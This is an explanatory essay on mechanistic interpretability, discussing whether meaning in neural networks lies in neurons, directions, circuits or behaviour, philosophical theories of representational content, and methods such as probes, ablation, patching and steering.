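# The meaningful unit of a neural network's representations: features, circuits or overall behaviour

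## What could count as a unit of meaning in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are right on many examples. The finished network often works well, but it comes with no description of what its internal numbers stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, try to provide that description. They say that some part of a network "represents" cats, or the subject of a sentence, or the city of Paris. They disagree about which kind of part can do this: a single number, a pattern across many numbers, a chain of computation, some portion of the stored numbers, or only the network's behaviour as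 a whole.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron, which computes one number. It multiplies each number it receives by a stored number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function σ. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron's output, or activation, is

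a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer. The graph of σ can't be a straight line, because then a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

Training changes a neural network's weights, which then stay fixed, while its activations are computed anew for each input. Someone looking for meaning can therefore look in either the weights or the activations.

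### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design with a few parts of its own. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Cats chase dogs" makes three or so. Each token has a position, and at each position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Layers never overwrite this list. They only add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe one layer in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation. If h is the residual stream when it reaches the layer, then

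h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Run this through the whole model and the stream at any depth equals the token's starting numbers plus everything that the layers so far have added. That is handy for anyone who wants to take the model apart, since each contribution is a separate term in a sum, and one can ask what would happen without it.

"Attn" stands for a set of parallel attention heads, the parts that move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every position available to it, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The head computes these attention weights afresh for each input, so they are not weights in the earlier sense. In "cats chase dogs", a head could carry information about "cats" to the position of "chase". "MLP" stands for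 multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons that treats each position separately. It expands the list of numbers into a wider layer of neurons, applies σ, shrinks the result back to the original length and adds it to the stream.

For a sense of scale, the small open model Pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8 heads each, 2,048 numbers in the residual stream at every position, and 8,192 neurons in each MLP block. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined this model in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

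### Activation vectors and directions

Write down, in order, all the numbers that a network produces at one place for one input, and you have an activation vector. Real ones are thousands of numbers long, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Imagine a toy layer with two neurons whose activations can be negative, and suppose the three words of the example give these vectors:

- "cats": (3, 4)
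- "chase": (−4, 3)
- "dogs": (4, −3)

Neither neuron alone is a good cat detector, because the first is higher for "dogs" than for "cats" and the second is nearly as high for "chase" as for "cats". But if we score each word by adding 0.6 times the first activation to 0.8 times the second, "cats" scores 5 and the other two words score 0. The pair (0.6, 0.8) defines a direction. If we plot each activation vector as a point, the direction is a line through the origin, and the score measures how far along that line the point lies.

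A single neuron is a special case of a direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1). In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) compare the parts that researchers use in causal explanations of networks. They point out that other directions are harder to identify, because numbers like 0.6 and 0.8 are not part of the original network and must be found, usually by training a second, smaller program. A network also has a finite number of neurons, so researchers can test them one by one, but there are infinitely many directions.

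Researchers accept this drawback because single neurons tend to be hard to interpret. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, one neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and no sensible label covers all three. Researchers usually call such a neuron "polysemantic". A popular explanation, known as superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons, in directions that overlap slightly.

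### Vehicle and content

If the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents cats, philosophers call the direction the vehicle and cats the content. The vehicle is the internal state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the territory. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that a vehicle must have the function of encoding information about something outside the system, and so of driving appropriate behaviour. Engineers often use "representation" more loosely, for any activation vector, whether or not it has this function.

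Interpretability researchers have mostly used one word, "feature", for both the representation inside a network and the thing it represents. Williams (2024) collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. The same paper mentions "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses "feature" for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but also applies it to a curve detector inside the network.

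Despite earlier complaints, researchers still use "feature" for both a vehicle, the part of the network that represents something, and a content, what it represents. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors, which makes it a vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input data, which makes it a content, and calls the direction a "feature vector". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called features, and attributes the confusion to disagreement about the right level of analysis. That explanation seems only partly right. Researchers do disagree about whether the vehicle is a neuron or a direction, but using "feature" for both a direction and what that direction represents, such as cats, is only an ambiguity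 in the word.

Distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle matters because they raise different research questions. One question about content is whether an image model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Questions about the vehicle include which layer holds the detector and whether it is one neuron or a direction across many. Two people can agree about the vehicle and still disagree about the content. The simplest way to avoid confusing the two is to use "feature" for the represented property and "feature direction" for the vehicle.

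### Candidates in a three-word sentence

Give a language model the sentence "cats chase dogs". Several things in it could be bearers of meaning.

One candidate is a direction for "cat" at the first word of "cats chase dogs". If the score along it is high for "cats" and "kittens" and low for nearly everything else, and if raising the score makes the model write about cats, there is a decent case that the direction represents cats. It doesn't represent chasing, though, and "dogs chase cats" would presumably also produce a high score, at the third word instead of the first. Adding more directions does not settle who is chasing unless something ties each word to its place. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate this with digits. If a network's state were a plain sum of one vector for 2, one for 1 and one for 7, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7,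 1 would have identical representations.

A larger candidate is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one task. A network needs a circuit of this sort to follow "cats" with "chase" rather than "chases". Yao and colleagues looked for one in Pythia-1b using phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject's position and pass on whether it is plural. The head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons act there to influence the verb's form. On this view, the unit of meaning is the arrangement of parts that registers "plural", moves that information and uses it. The circuit tracks the subject's grammatical number, but not who does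 what. In "cats are chased by dogs", the subject is still "cats", but the dogs do the chasing.

One could also split the weights into pieces and ask whether each piece has a job that makes sense on its own.

The largest candidate is the whole model's behaviour. After a model reads a sentence about a chase involving dogs, we can ask it who is chasing, who is running away and whether the dogs have reason to worry. One might hold that the model's grasp of the sentence is just the pattern of its answers, including those it would give to questions nobody has asked.

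Information that is evident in a model's answers may be hard to find inside the model. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) took sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared the activation vector for each with the vectors for two variants, one with the same meaning in the passive ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and one with the roles swapped ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models they tested, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. About 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive to be more similar. A classifier trained on the activation vectors did only a little better than chance, mostly under 60 per cent, at telling whether two sentences had the same roles, but one trained on the attention weights of a single head in BERT, one of the four models,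 reached 79 per cent. The models are old (the newest dates from 2023), and the classifiers could find only linear patterns. Still, information about who did what was faint in the activation vectors, where most people would look first, and fairly clear in the attention weights of that one head.

### Four questions in one

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, states flatly that the fundamental unit of neural network representations is a feature. Whether that is true depends on what "unit" means, since asking what the unit is can mean asking at least four different questions.

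1. **Which part has content?** This asks which internal state is about cats, and it needs some account of what makes a state about cats and not about cat-shaped things.

2. **Which part has a distinct causal role?** Here the test is to change the part and see what else changes. A part can carry information that the rest of the network never uses, so *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) treats readability and influence on behaviour as separate properties of a direction. Even a part that does have influence may not have the influence its label suggests. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a direction in a Google model that is strongly active on the word "primary". When they turned it up, the model did not start writing about primary things. At high strength it produced "school" over and over, as if the last word had been "primary".

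3. **Which part can a person understand?** Barez and colleagues allow that a network may have stable, reusable concepts for which people have no words. If so, a part could have content and do real work while nobody manages to label it.

4. **Which part best explains or predicts what the network does?** The answer varies with what one wants to know, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge ways of dividing up a network largely on this basis.

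These questions can have different answers in the same model. Yao and colleagues studied the finished Pythia-1b and copies saved during its training. Less than 2 per cent of the way through training, the model already chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence in 99 per cent of test pairs. At the end of training, the figure was about 95 per cent. Although this behaviour changed little, the mechanism behind it changed. Two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information at first, but a head in layer 13 later became the main route, and many of the same neurons switched from one route to the other.

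So the part with the causal role changed, but the content, the number of the subject, presumably stayed the same. A single direction in the layer-13 head's output affects the verb about as much as the whole head does, so the whole head is not the best candidate for the vehicle of that content. The easiest parts to understand are the ten neurons at the subject, which work as plural detectors. Some of the neurons near the output are more puzzling because they seem to push towards the wrong verb.

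At either point in training, someone could have used the model's past answers to predict whether it would write "chase" or "chases" without examining its heads, but those answers would not have helped them predict the effect of removing a head from layer 15.

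## Content: what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another

Suppose that a language model trained only on text has a direction that is active when the text is about cats and almost never otherwise. It responds to "the cat sat by the fire" and to "my tabby won't stop purring". Most researchers would label the direction "cats", but the same observations fit other labels. The direction might represent the word "cat" and a few related words, such as "kitten" and "tabby". Or it might represent a pattern of co-occurring words, in which "purr", "whiskers" and "litter" appear close together. Both alternatives are plausible because the model was trained on these words but has had no contact with cats themselves.

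Philosophers faced the same problem with brains long before language models existed. Some of a frog's neurons respond to flies but also to other small dark things, so it is unclear what they represent. Philosophers' theories appeal to the information a state carries, how later processing uses the state, the history that gave it a function, or the way a whole set of states mirrors a set of things. Most current theories combine these factors. Taken separately, the factors lead to different conclusions about what the cat direction means and which parts of a network can have content at all.

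### Information and error

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the condition in causal terms: a vehicle R represents X because instances of X reliably cause R. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the amount of information with a standard formula:

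I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

H(R), the entropy of R, is the uncertainty about R before one knows X, and H(R | X) is the uncertainty that remains after one learns X. If R and X are independent, the two entropies are equal and the information is zero.

In an invented sample of 1,000 passages, 100 are about cats and 10 are about raccoons. The direction is active on 90 of the cat passages, all 10 raccoon passages and nothing else. It carries 0.34 bits of information about whether a passage concerns cats, and 0.42 bits about whether it concerns cats or raccoons. If the direction represents whatever it carries the most information about, it means "cat or raccoon", and its activity on raccoon passages is not an error. We would like to say instead that it represents cats and is sometimes wrong about raccoons.

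Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Millière and Buckner's version, flies and the occasional bee cause the same state in a frog, so a simple causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee". A theory of content must rule out such answers, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Otherwise "this state represents cats" would mean only that certain inputs cause the state. We would also lose a common way of explaining mistakes. If a model recommends a scratching post for a raccoon, one natural explanation is that an internal state wrongly registered a cat. That explanation requires the state to be about cats even when a raccoon causes it.

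Error also matters in practice. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, describes a hypothetical direction that represents horses but is also active for some cows seen at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations would think the direction is polysemantic, when it has one meaning and the network sometimes makes mistakes. The same could be true of a cat direction that is active on raccoons.

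The choice between cats and words is even harder for an informational theory. Words are the model's only input, so the direction always tracks some pattern of words perfectly, however complicated that pattern is, and it can't track cats as reliably.

Information doesn't single out a unit either, since a neuron, a direction, a whole layer and the number of times the letter "c" appears can all carry information about cats. The input text carries at least as much information about its topic as anything the network computes from it, so if carrying information were all that mattered, the text would represent its topic at least as well as any internal state. Yetman notes that mutual information is also symmetric, so cats carry exactly as much information about a direction as the direction carries about cats.

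### Use and the consumer

A theory based on use explains a state's content by the state's effects. On Millière and Buckner's account of this condition, R represents X if it leads the network to process and respond to its input in ways appropriate to X. Changing R should then change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the supposed content. For example, weakening the cat direction should make "purred" less likely as the next word without affecting the probability of "barked". Harding proposed experimental criteria of this kind for language models in 2023.

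Yetman combines information and use in four conditions that together suffice for representation. A system S has a representation R of a feature z if

- R carries information about z,
- S is able to exploit that information,
- exploiting it enables S's robust behaviour towards z, and
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The running example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink available where it was printed, but nothing a traveller does with the map depends on the information about ink, so the map represents only the streets. A traveller who always holds the map the wrong way round will get lost every time, but Yetman still counts this as using the map because the behaviour is robust, even though it fails.

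Use theories rule out many candidate units. They hold that the cat direction has content only if a later part of the network, its consumer, takes it as input and processes it in a way suited to cats, so a direction that no later layer uses has no content, even if it closely tracks cats.

Affecting the output may not be enough to make a state a representation either. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a 2026 collection of papers on representation, summarises an argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey about the brain. Krakauer and Ramsey think that calling a state a "causal mediator", a link in the chain from input to output, can explain and predict as much as calling it a representation. Before calling it a representation, they want evidence of how higher-level operations use it. By that standard, a researcher who ablates the cat direction and finds that the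 model stops writing about cats has shown that the direction is a causal mediator, but not that it is a representation.

How a network uses an internal state does little to settle whether the state represents cats or words about cats. Writing "purred" is an appropriate response to cats and an equally appropriate way to continue text containing words about cats. Calling either response appropriate also requires a standard, which use alone doesn't supply.

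### Could it all be a look-up table?

A sceptic might reply that nothing in the model represents anything, because the model retrieves its answers from a huge memorised table. According to Yetman, critics who describe language models as stitching together sequences from their training data can be read as holding this view. A table returns only what somebody has put into it, so a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Researchers can therefore test the view by giving models inputs that they can't have memorised, and Yetman relies on two experiments of this type.

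Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. When tested on ordinary games, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

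In the other, Patel and Pavlick showed a pretrained GPT model 60 numerical colour codes with their names and asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the examples paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, which is hard to explain if it was looking up memorised pairs.

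Yetman concludes that language models sometimes use look-up tables, but not always. Even so, good behaviour on new inputs doesn't prove that a model uses representations. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner asks her to collect the children from school on her way home, a trip she has never made from her current location. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, but she may instead have tried every possible route or followed a rule of thumb, such as taking every second right turn. Philosophers who ascribe beliefs based on behaviour alone can ignore the difference, but anyone looking for the internal state that carries the content has to examine the system's inner workings.

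Millière and Buckner describe experiments that altered Othello-GPT's activations to "flip" one square of the board, after which the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The table view therefore fails for Othello-GPT. But they also cite later work suggesting that the model relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, so its representation may be messier than a single map of the board.

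Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent features of text or features of the world, which is the question still in dispute about the cat direction.

### Content from a history of selection

Teleosemantics ties content to biological-style function. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why evolution kept it. In the same way, a state represents X if selection favoured it for carrying information about X that helped the system do well. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, a state that selection favoured for tracking cats is still about cats when a raccoon sets it off, so misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

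*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a language model's training is similar enough to natural selection to count as a history of selection. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to stay, much as traits that improve fitness do. The important difference is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the error.

The same history can support more than one content, though. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that toads' perceptual states, which helped their ancestors hunt flies, represent small, dark, moving objects. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea on the similar case of frogs. Frogs kept snapping at little black flying things because those things tended to be flies, or at least nutritious. Williams therefore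 describes the frog's task as catching flies or food, so a frog that swallows a black pellet has failed at it. If the frog's state represents only small dark objects, it has made no mistake. Roughly the same choice arises with language models, whose states might represent cats or only cat-like patterns of words.

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* would explain misrepresentation without appealing to history. On this view, a horse neuron that is active for a cow at night is mistaken if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. This is simpler than teleosemantics and fits many everyday mistakes. But a text-only model predicts text, so its failed predictions are primarily about words, and the question of what its internal states mean remains open.

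Millière and Buckner offer a way to test whether a particular error is a misrepresentation, once a theory has supplied the standard of correctness. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject and the model writes a plural verb. Researchers train a classifier to detect grammatical number from the activations, and check whether it outputs "plural" here. If it does, they push the activations towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model now writes the right verb, its original error was probably a misrepresentation. The same procedure could test whether the cat direction is responsible for the scratching post in the raccoon example.

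According to teleosemantics, what a part of a network represents depends on what training rewarded, so it cannot be determined by examining only the finished network. This makes the meaningful unit harder to identify. In principle, two networks with identical weights could differ in content.

### Cats or text about cats

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further, often by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

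In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they think some vectors inside a model trained only on text are about things in the world, such as dogs or uranium. They set two conditions. The first is a causal and informational link to the world, which may be indirect. People who write text live among cats, so what they write carries information about cats. Humans also rely on such indirect links when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books and testimony. The second condition is a suitable history of selection, which they argue mainly fine-tuning can provide. If developers reward a model for factual accuracy, its success depends on how the world is, and the states that help it give true answers persist because they carry information about the world. In a fine-tuned chatbot, the cat direction could then represent cats. They make a more tentative case for pretraining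 alone, mostly in closed domains such as board games.

The argument implies that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent things in the world. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, if that is all its training rewarded.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses the same teleosemantic theory and reaches a very different conclusion. It argues that activation vectors and features in a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) raises the related objection that the selection history of language models gets its connection to the world from the human raters.

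Suppose most raters believe that milk is good for adult cats, which is false for most cats. They will reward a model for recommending it. Their belief, rather than the facts about cats, then shapes the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that accuracy was still the standard and the raters applied it badly, as a faulty thermometer may mislead someone trying to measure temperature. That is fair, but it bases the standard on the developers' intentions, when the theory was supposed to base it on what training actually selected. The objection seems strongest where human opinion is the only check. It has less force against the newer robot models that Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training can favour internal states that help the robot choose successful actions.

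Williams gives an example in which the task determines whether a model has made an error. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at the task of naming the capital but succeed at the task of predicting what people write. Like the critics, Williams thinks that pretraining alone sets only the task of prediction. But a model might still represent the real world in order to predict text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start with the correct capital and then adjust its answer. A purely pretrained model could therefore have a direction for cats themselves, if that were a good way to predict text about them.

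Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents do not match human concepts at all. The cat direction might represent something like "small animals that people write about fondly", or something we have no phrase for.

### Content from structure

The last theory starts with a set of states and the relations among them. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, states the mathematical part. Let X be a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and Y a set of things with a relation R′. A function f from X to Y preserves the structure if, for any two vehicles x₁ and x₂,

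R(x₁, x₂) if and only if R′(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For instance, two vectors are close together exactly when the animals assigned to them are similar. Mallory used to require the matching to be one-to-one, but now agrees with another philosopher, Corey Maley, that two vehicles can have the same content.

A match of this kind is far too easy to find. Williams points out that distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. So the system must also exploit the match. Its processing has to be sensitive to the relations among its own states, and its success has to depend on how well those relations mirror the things in question. The standard example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses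 this to find short routes.

There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations among their vectors. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a model adds at certain layers when it produces "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland. Adding the same vector to the state for "China" made the model produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

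It is harder to tell whether the relations mirror the world or only the language. Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of activation vectors for colour words in BERT and two similar models modestly but measurably resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. But people use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that tracked only how the words are used would also show this resemblance. The same problem applies to the vectors for "cat", "dog" and "income".

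Williams suggests looking at cases where word statistics don't match the facts. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. One could shift a model's vectors towards the real pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the common word pairs, and see which change improves performance more. Chen and colleagues did something like half of this. They pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and two models got much worse at identifying each city's country. But they didn't try a rival structure based on word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

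If a structural theory is right, a single direction is too small a unit to have content by itself. The vector for "cat" represents cats because of its position relative to the vectors for "kitten", "tiger" and "dog", much as a dot on a map stands for a town only because of where the other dots are. On this view, content belongs first to the whole system of states, and each state has content because of its place in that system.

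### Several vehicles in one model

Mallory doubts that a language model has only one kind of vehicle for content. Directions are one kind, and distances between activation vectors are another because attention heads compute with them. A head compares vectors from different positions by taking their dot product (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), which makes the relation between the vectors available to later processing. Older recurrent networks compress what they have read into a single running vector and have no operation that compares one vector with another. The distances exist there too, but on Mallory's account they represent nothing because the network never uses them. The weights can also store content that no current activation expresses.

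Representations also vary in format. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can label "cat" with an arbitrary number, while a direction along which activity rises with an animal's size would mirror what it represents.

In "the cat ignored the dog because it was tired", a direction might carry the information that the text concerns cats, and a relation between two vectors might link "it" to "cat". The weights might store the fact that cats have whiskers, which the sentence doesn't mention. These would be different contents in different vehicles, so a search restricted to directions would miss some of them. Mallory assumes that networks represent something and argues mainly about what the architecture makes possible. The argument doesn't establish which distances and weights have content in a given model.

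A use theory has trouble assigning content to a fact stored in the weights, because nothing in the network uses it until a suitable input arrives. Such a fact suits teleosemantics almost ideally, because training changes the weights directly and changes activations only through them.

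## Methods for attributing meaning to internal parts

Applying a theory of content to a real model requires knowing what the model's parts respond to and what they do. Researchers find this out by reading the inputs that activate a part, by training a small program to extract information from it, or by changing it and watching the output. More recently, they have trained language models to describe activations in words. For all of these methods, researchers must first decide what counts as a part, and a good result can make that decision look better supported than it is.

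### Labels from examples

The simplest method is to run the model on a large collection of text, record how active a part is at each token, and read the passages where it is most active. If the top twenty passages are all about cats, researchers label the part "cats". This works for any part that gives one number per input, such as a neuron, a direction, or a latent in a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions, and each latent is one entry in its dictionary of directions.

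Large models have too many parts for people to label, so language models now do much of the labelling. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2. A language model was given the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a label for it. Then, given only the label, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of test passages. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

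Intruder detection tests whether the passages that strongly activate a part have something recognisable in common, without needing a label for it. A human or machine judge sees several of these passages and one that doesn't activate the part strongly, and has to pick the odd one out. This is easy if four passages are about cats and one is about tax. If the judge does no better than chance, the passages probably have nothing recognisable in common. A high score shows that they share something but doesn't identify what, and it gives little information about passages that activate the part weakly.

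Some scores for labels similarly fail to separate the right label from one that is too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that is active on pets and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label is 100 per cent for both "pet" and "animal". The share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron is only 50 per cent for "animal", but 100 per cent for both "pet" and "dog". Only a measure that penalises both kinds of mistake picks out "pet". One such measure is overlap, the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

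They turned this into two sanity checks and ran them on 18 scoring methods, using neurons and probes from vision and language models. Both checks start from a good label for a neuron. One randomly deletes half of the inputs marked as fitting the label, making it too narrow, and the other marks random extra inputs until the number has doubled, making it too broad. A sensible score should fall both times. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which it did.

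| Scoring method | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Share of fitting inputs that are active | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Overlap | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |

Only five of the 18 methods passed. The last row is worrying because Bills and colleagues scored their labels this way, on a sample of half highly activating inputs and half random ones. Most failures came from parts that are rarely active. If a latent is active on one token in ten thousand, a random sample contains hardly any tokens that could show a label is too broad. In a further test on neurons with known functions, correlation over all inputs was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones.

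In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe even an excellent label as a prediction of when a part will be active, which leaves open what the part does. For example, the direction that Arad and colleagues found was active on "primary" but made the model write "school". Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that automated labels can score well on random structure.

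### Probes and a pair of correlated neurons

A researcher who already has a property in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input and predicts the property. To probe for grammatical number, the researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the activation vector for each, trains the probe on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. The most common kind of probe is linear, which means it scores each vector along one direction and compares the score with a threshold.

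If the probe does well on the test sentences, the activations carry information about number. It doesn't follow that the network uses it. Suppose a toy network has two neurons, a₁ and a₂, and in every sentence we have, both are 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. The network chooses its verb by computing

v = 4a₁ − 2

and writes "chase" if v is positive and "chases" if it is negative. The second neuron isn't connected to the output at all.

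A probe on a₁ is right every time, and so is a probe on a₂. More sentences of the same kind won't help, because the two neurons never differ. But we can reach into the network while it reads "cats" and change one of them:

| Change | a₁ | a₂ | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | chase |
| Set a₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | chases |
| Set a₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | chase |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | chases |

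Only a₁ affects the verb, but the last row can mislead us. A probe trained on both neurons may well weight them equally, which gives the direction (1, 1). If we then subtract (1, 1) from the activation vector, the verb changes, and we seem to have confirmed that the network represents number along that direction. In fact, the second neuron's component has no effect on the verb. The intervention was sound, but it tested a direction we had taken from the probe.

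*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability with neuroscience and cites a similar finding from a study of human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorised the object.

### Ablation, patching and steering

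Researchers have three common ways to change a part. Ablation removes its contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, as with a₁ above. If the model then gets worse at choosing verbs, the part matters for that task on the inputs tested. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing attention head, to a degree that varies between inputs. Removing one part can also disrupt others. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after losing it permanently. The sudden silencing seems to have disrupted other circuits that can manage without the region.

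Activation patching saves activations from one run of a model and inserts them at the same place in another run. For example, activations saved while the model reads "the cat" might be inserted while it reads "the cats". If the verb changes from "chase" to "chases", the inserted state carries enough of the difference between the two inputs to switch the verb. An advantage over ablation is that the network really produces the inserted state. But the result can depend on the choice of second input and on how the change is measured. As Joshi and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show that the patched part is necessary, or that no other part would have worked.

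Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation vector h:

h → h + αv

A larger α gives a stronger push. If pushing along v reliably makes a model more polite, then v is a way to control politeness. But the model may never use v for this purpose on its own, and v may mix politeness with other traits, such as formality.

Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that researchers often claim more than such experiments can support. They sort claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the change has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal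 mechanism or that the change will work against new attacks. The hardest claims to support are about a single case, such as that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its defences. Even if such a claim is correct, it may not hold for other prompts.

They then examined 186 claims from 50 papers. For roughly half of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method had established, for example when a paper reported a patching result by saying that a part "encodes" something. In this pilot study, they judged claims partly by their verbs, which some researchers may use loosely. I don't think the result shows that half of the findings are wrong, and neither do they.

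### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines probes and interventions into a test for representation. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, one needs to know what it would take for BERT to represent parts of speech at all. Harding asks whether a pattern of activations, meaning all the activation vectors that a model produces at one place across the inputs of a task, meets three criteria:

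- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation vector can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe establishes information. If Z is the property and h the activation vector, the probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can't be lower than H(Z | h), the remaining uncertainty about Z. Therefore

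I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − error

If half of the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

Use requires an intervention that reduces this information and changes nothing else. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode it, so Harding lets probes stand in for them. An intervention a counts as removing information if, for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in,

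H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Every such probe's predictions must become less certain. Harding suggests that plausible stand-ins should be linear and no larger than necessary, but does not settle the full list.

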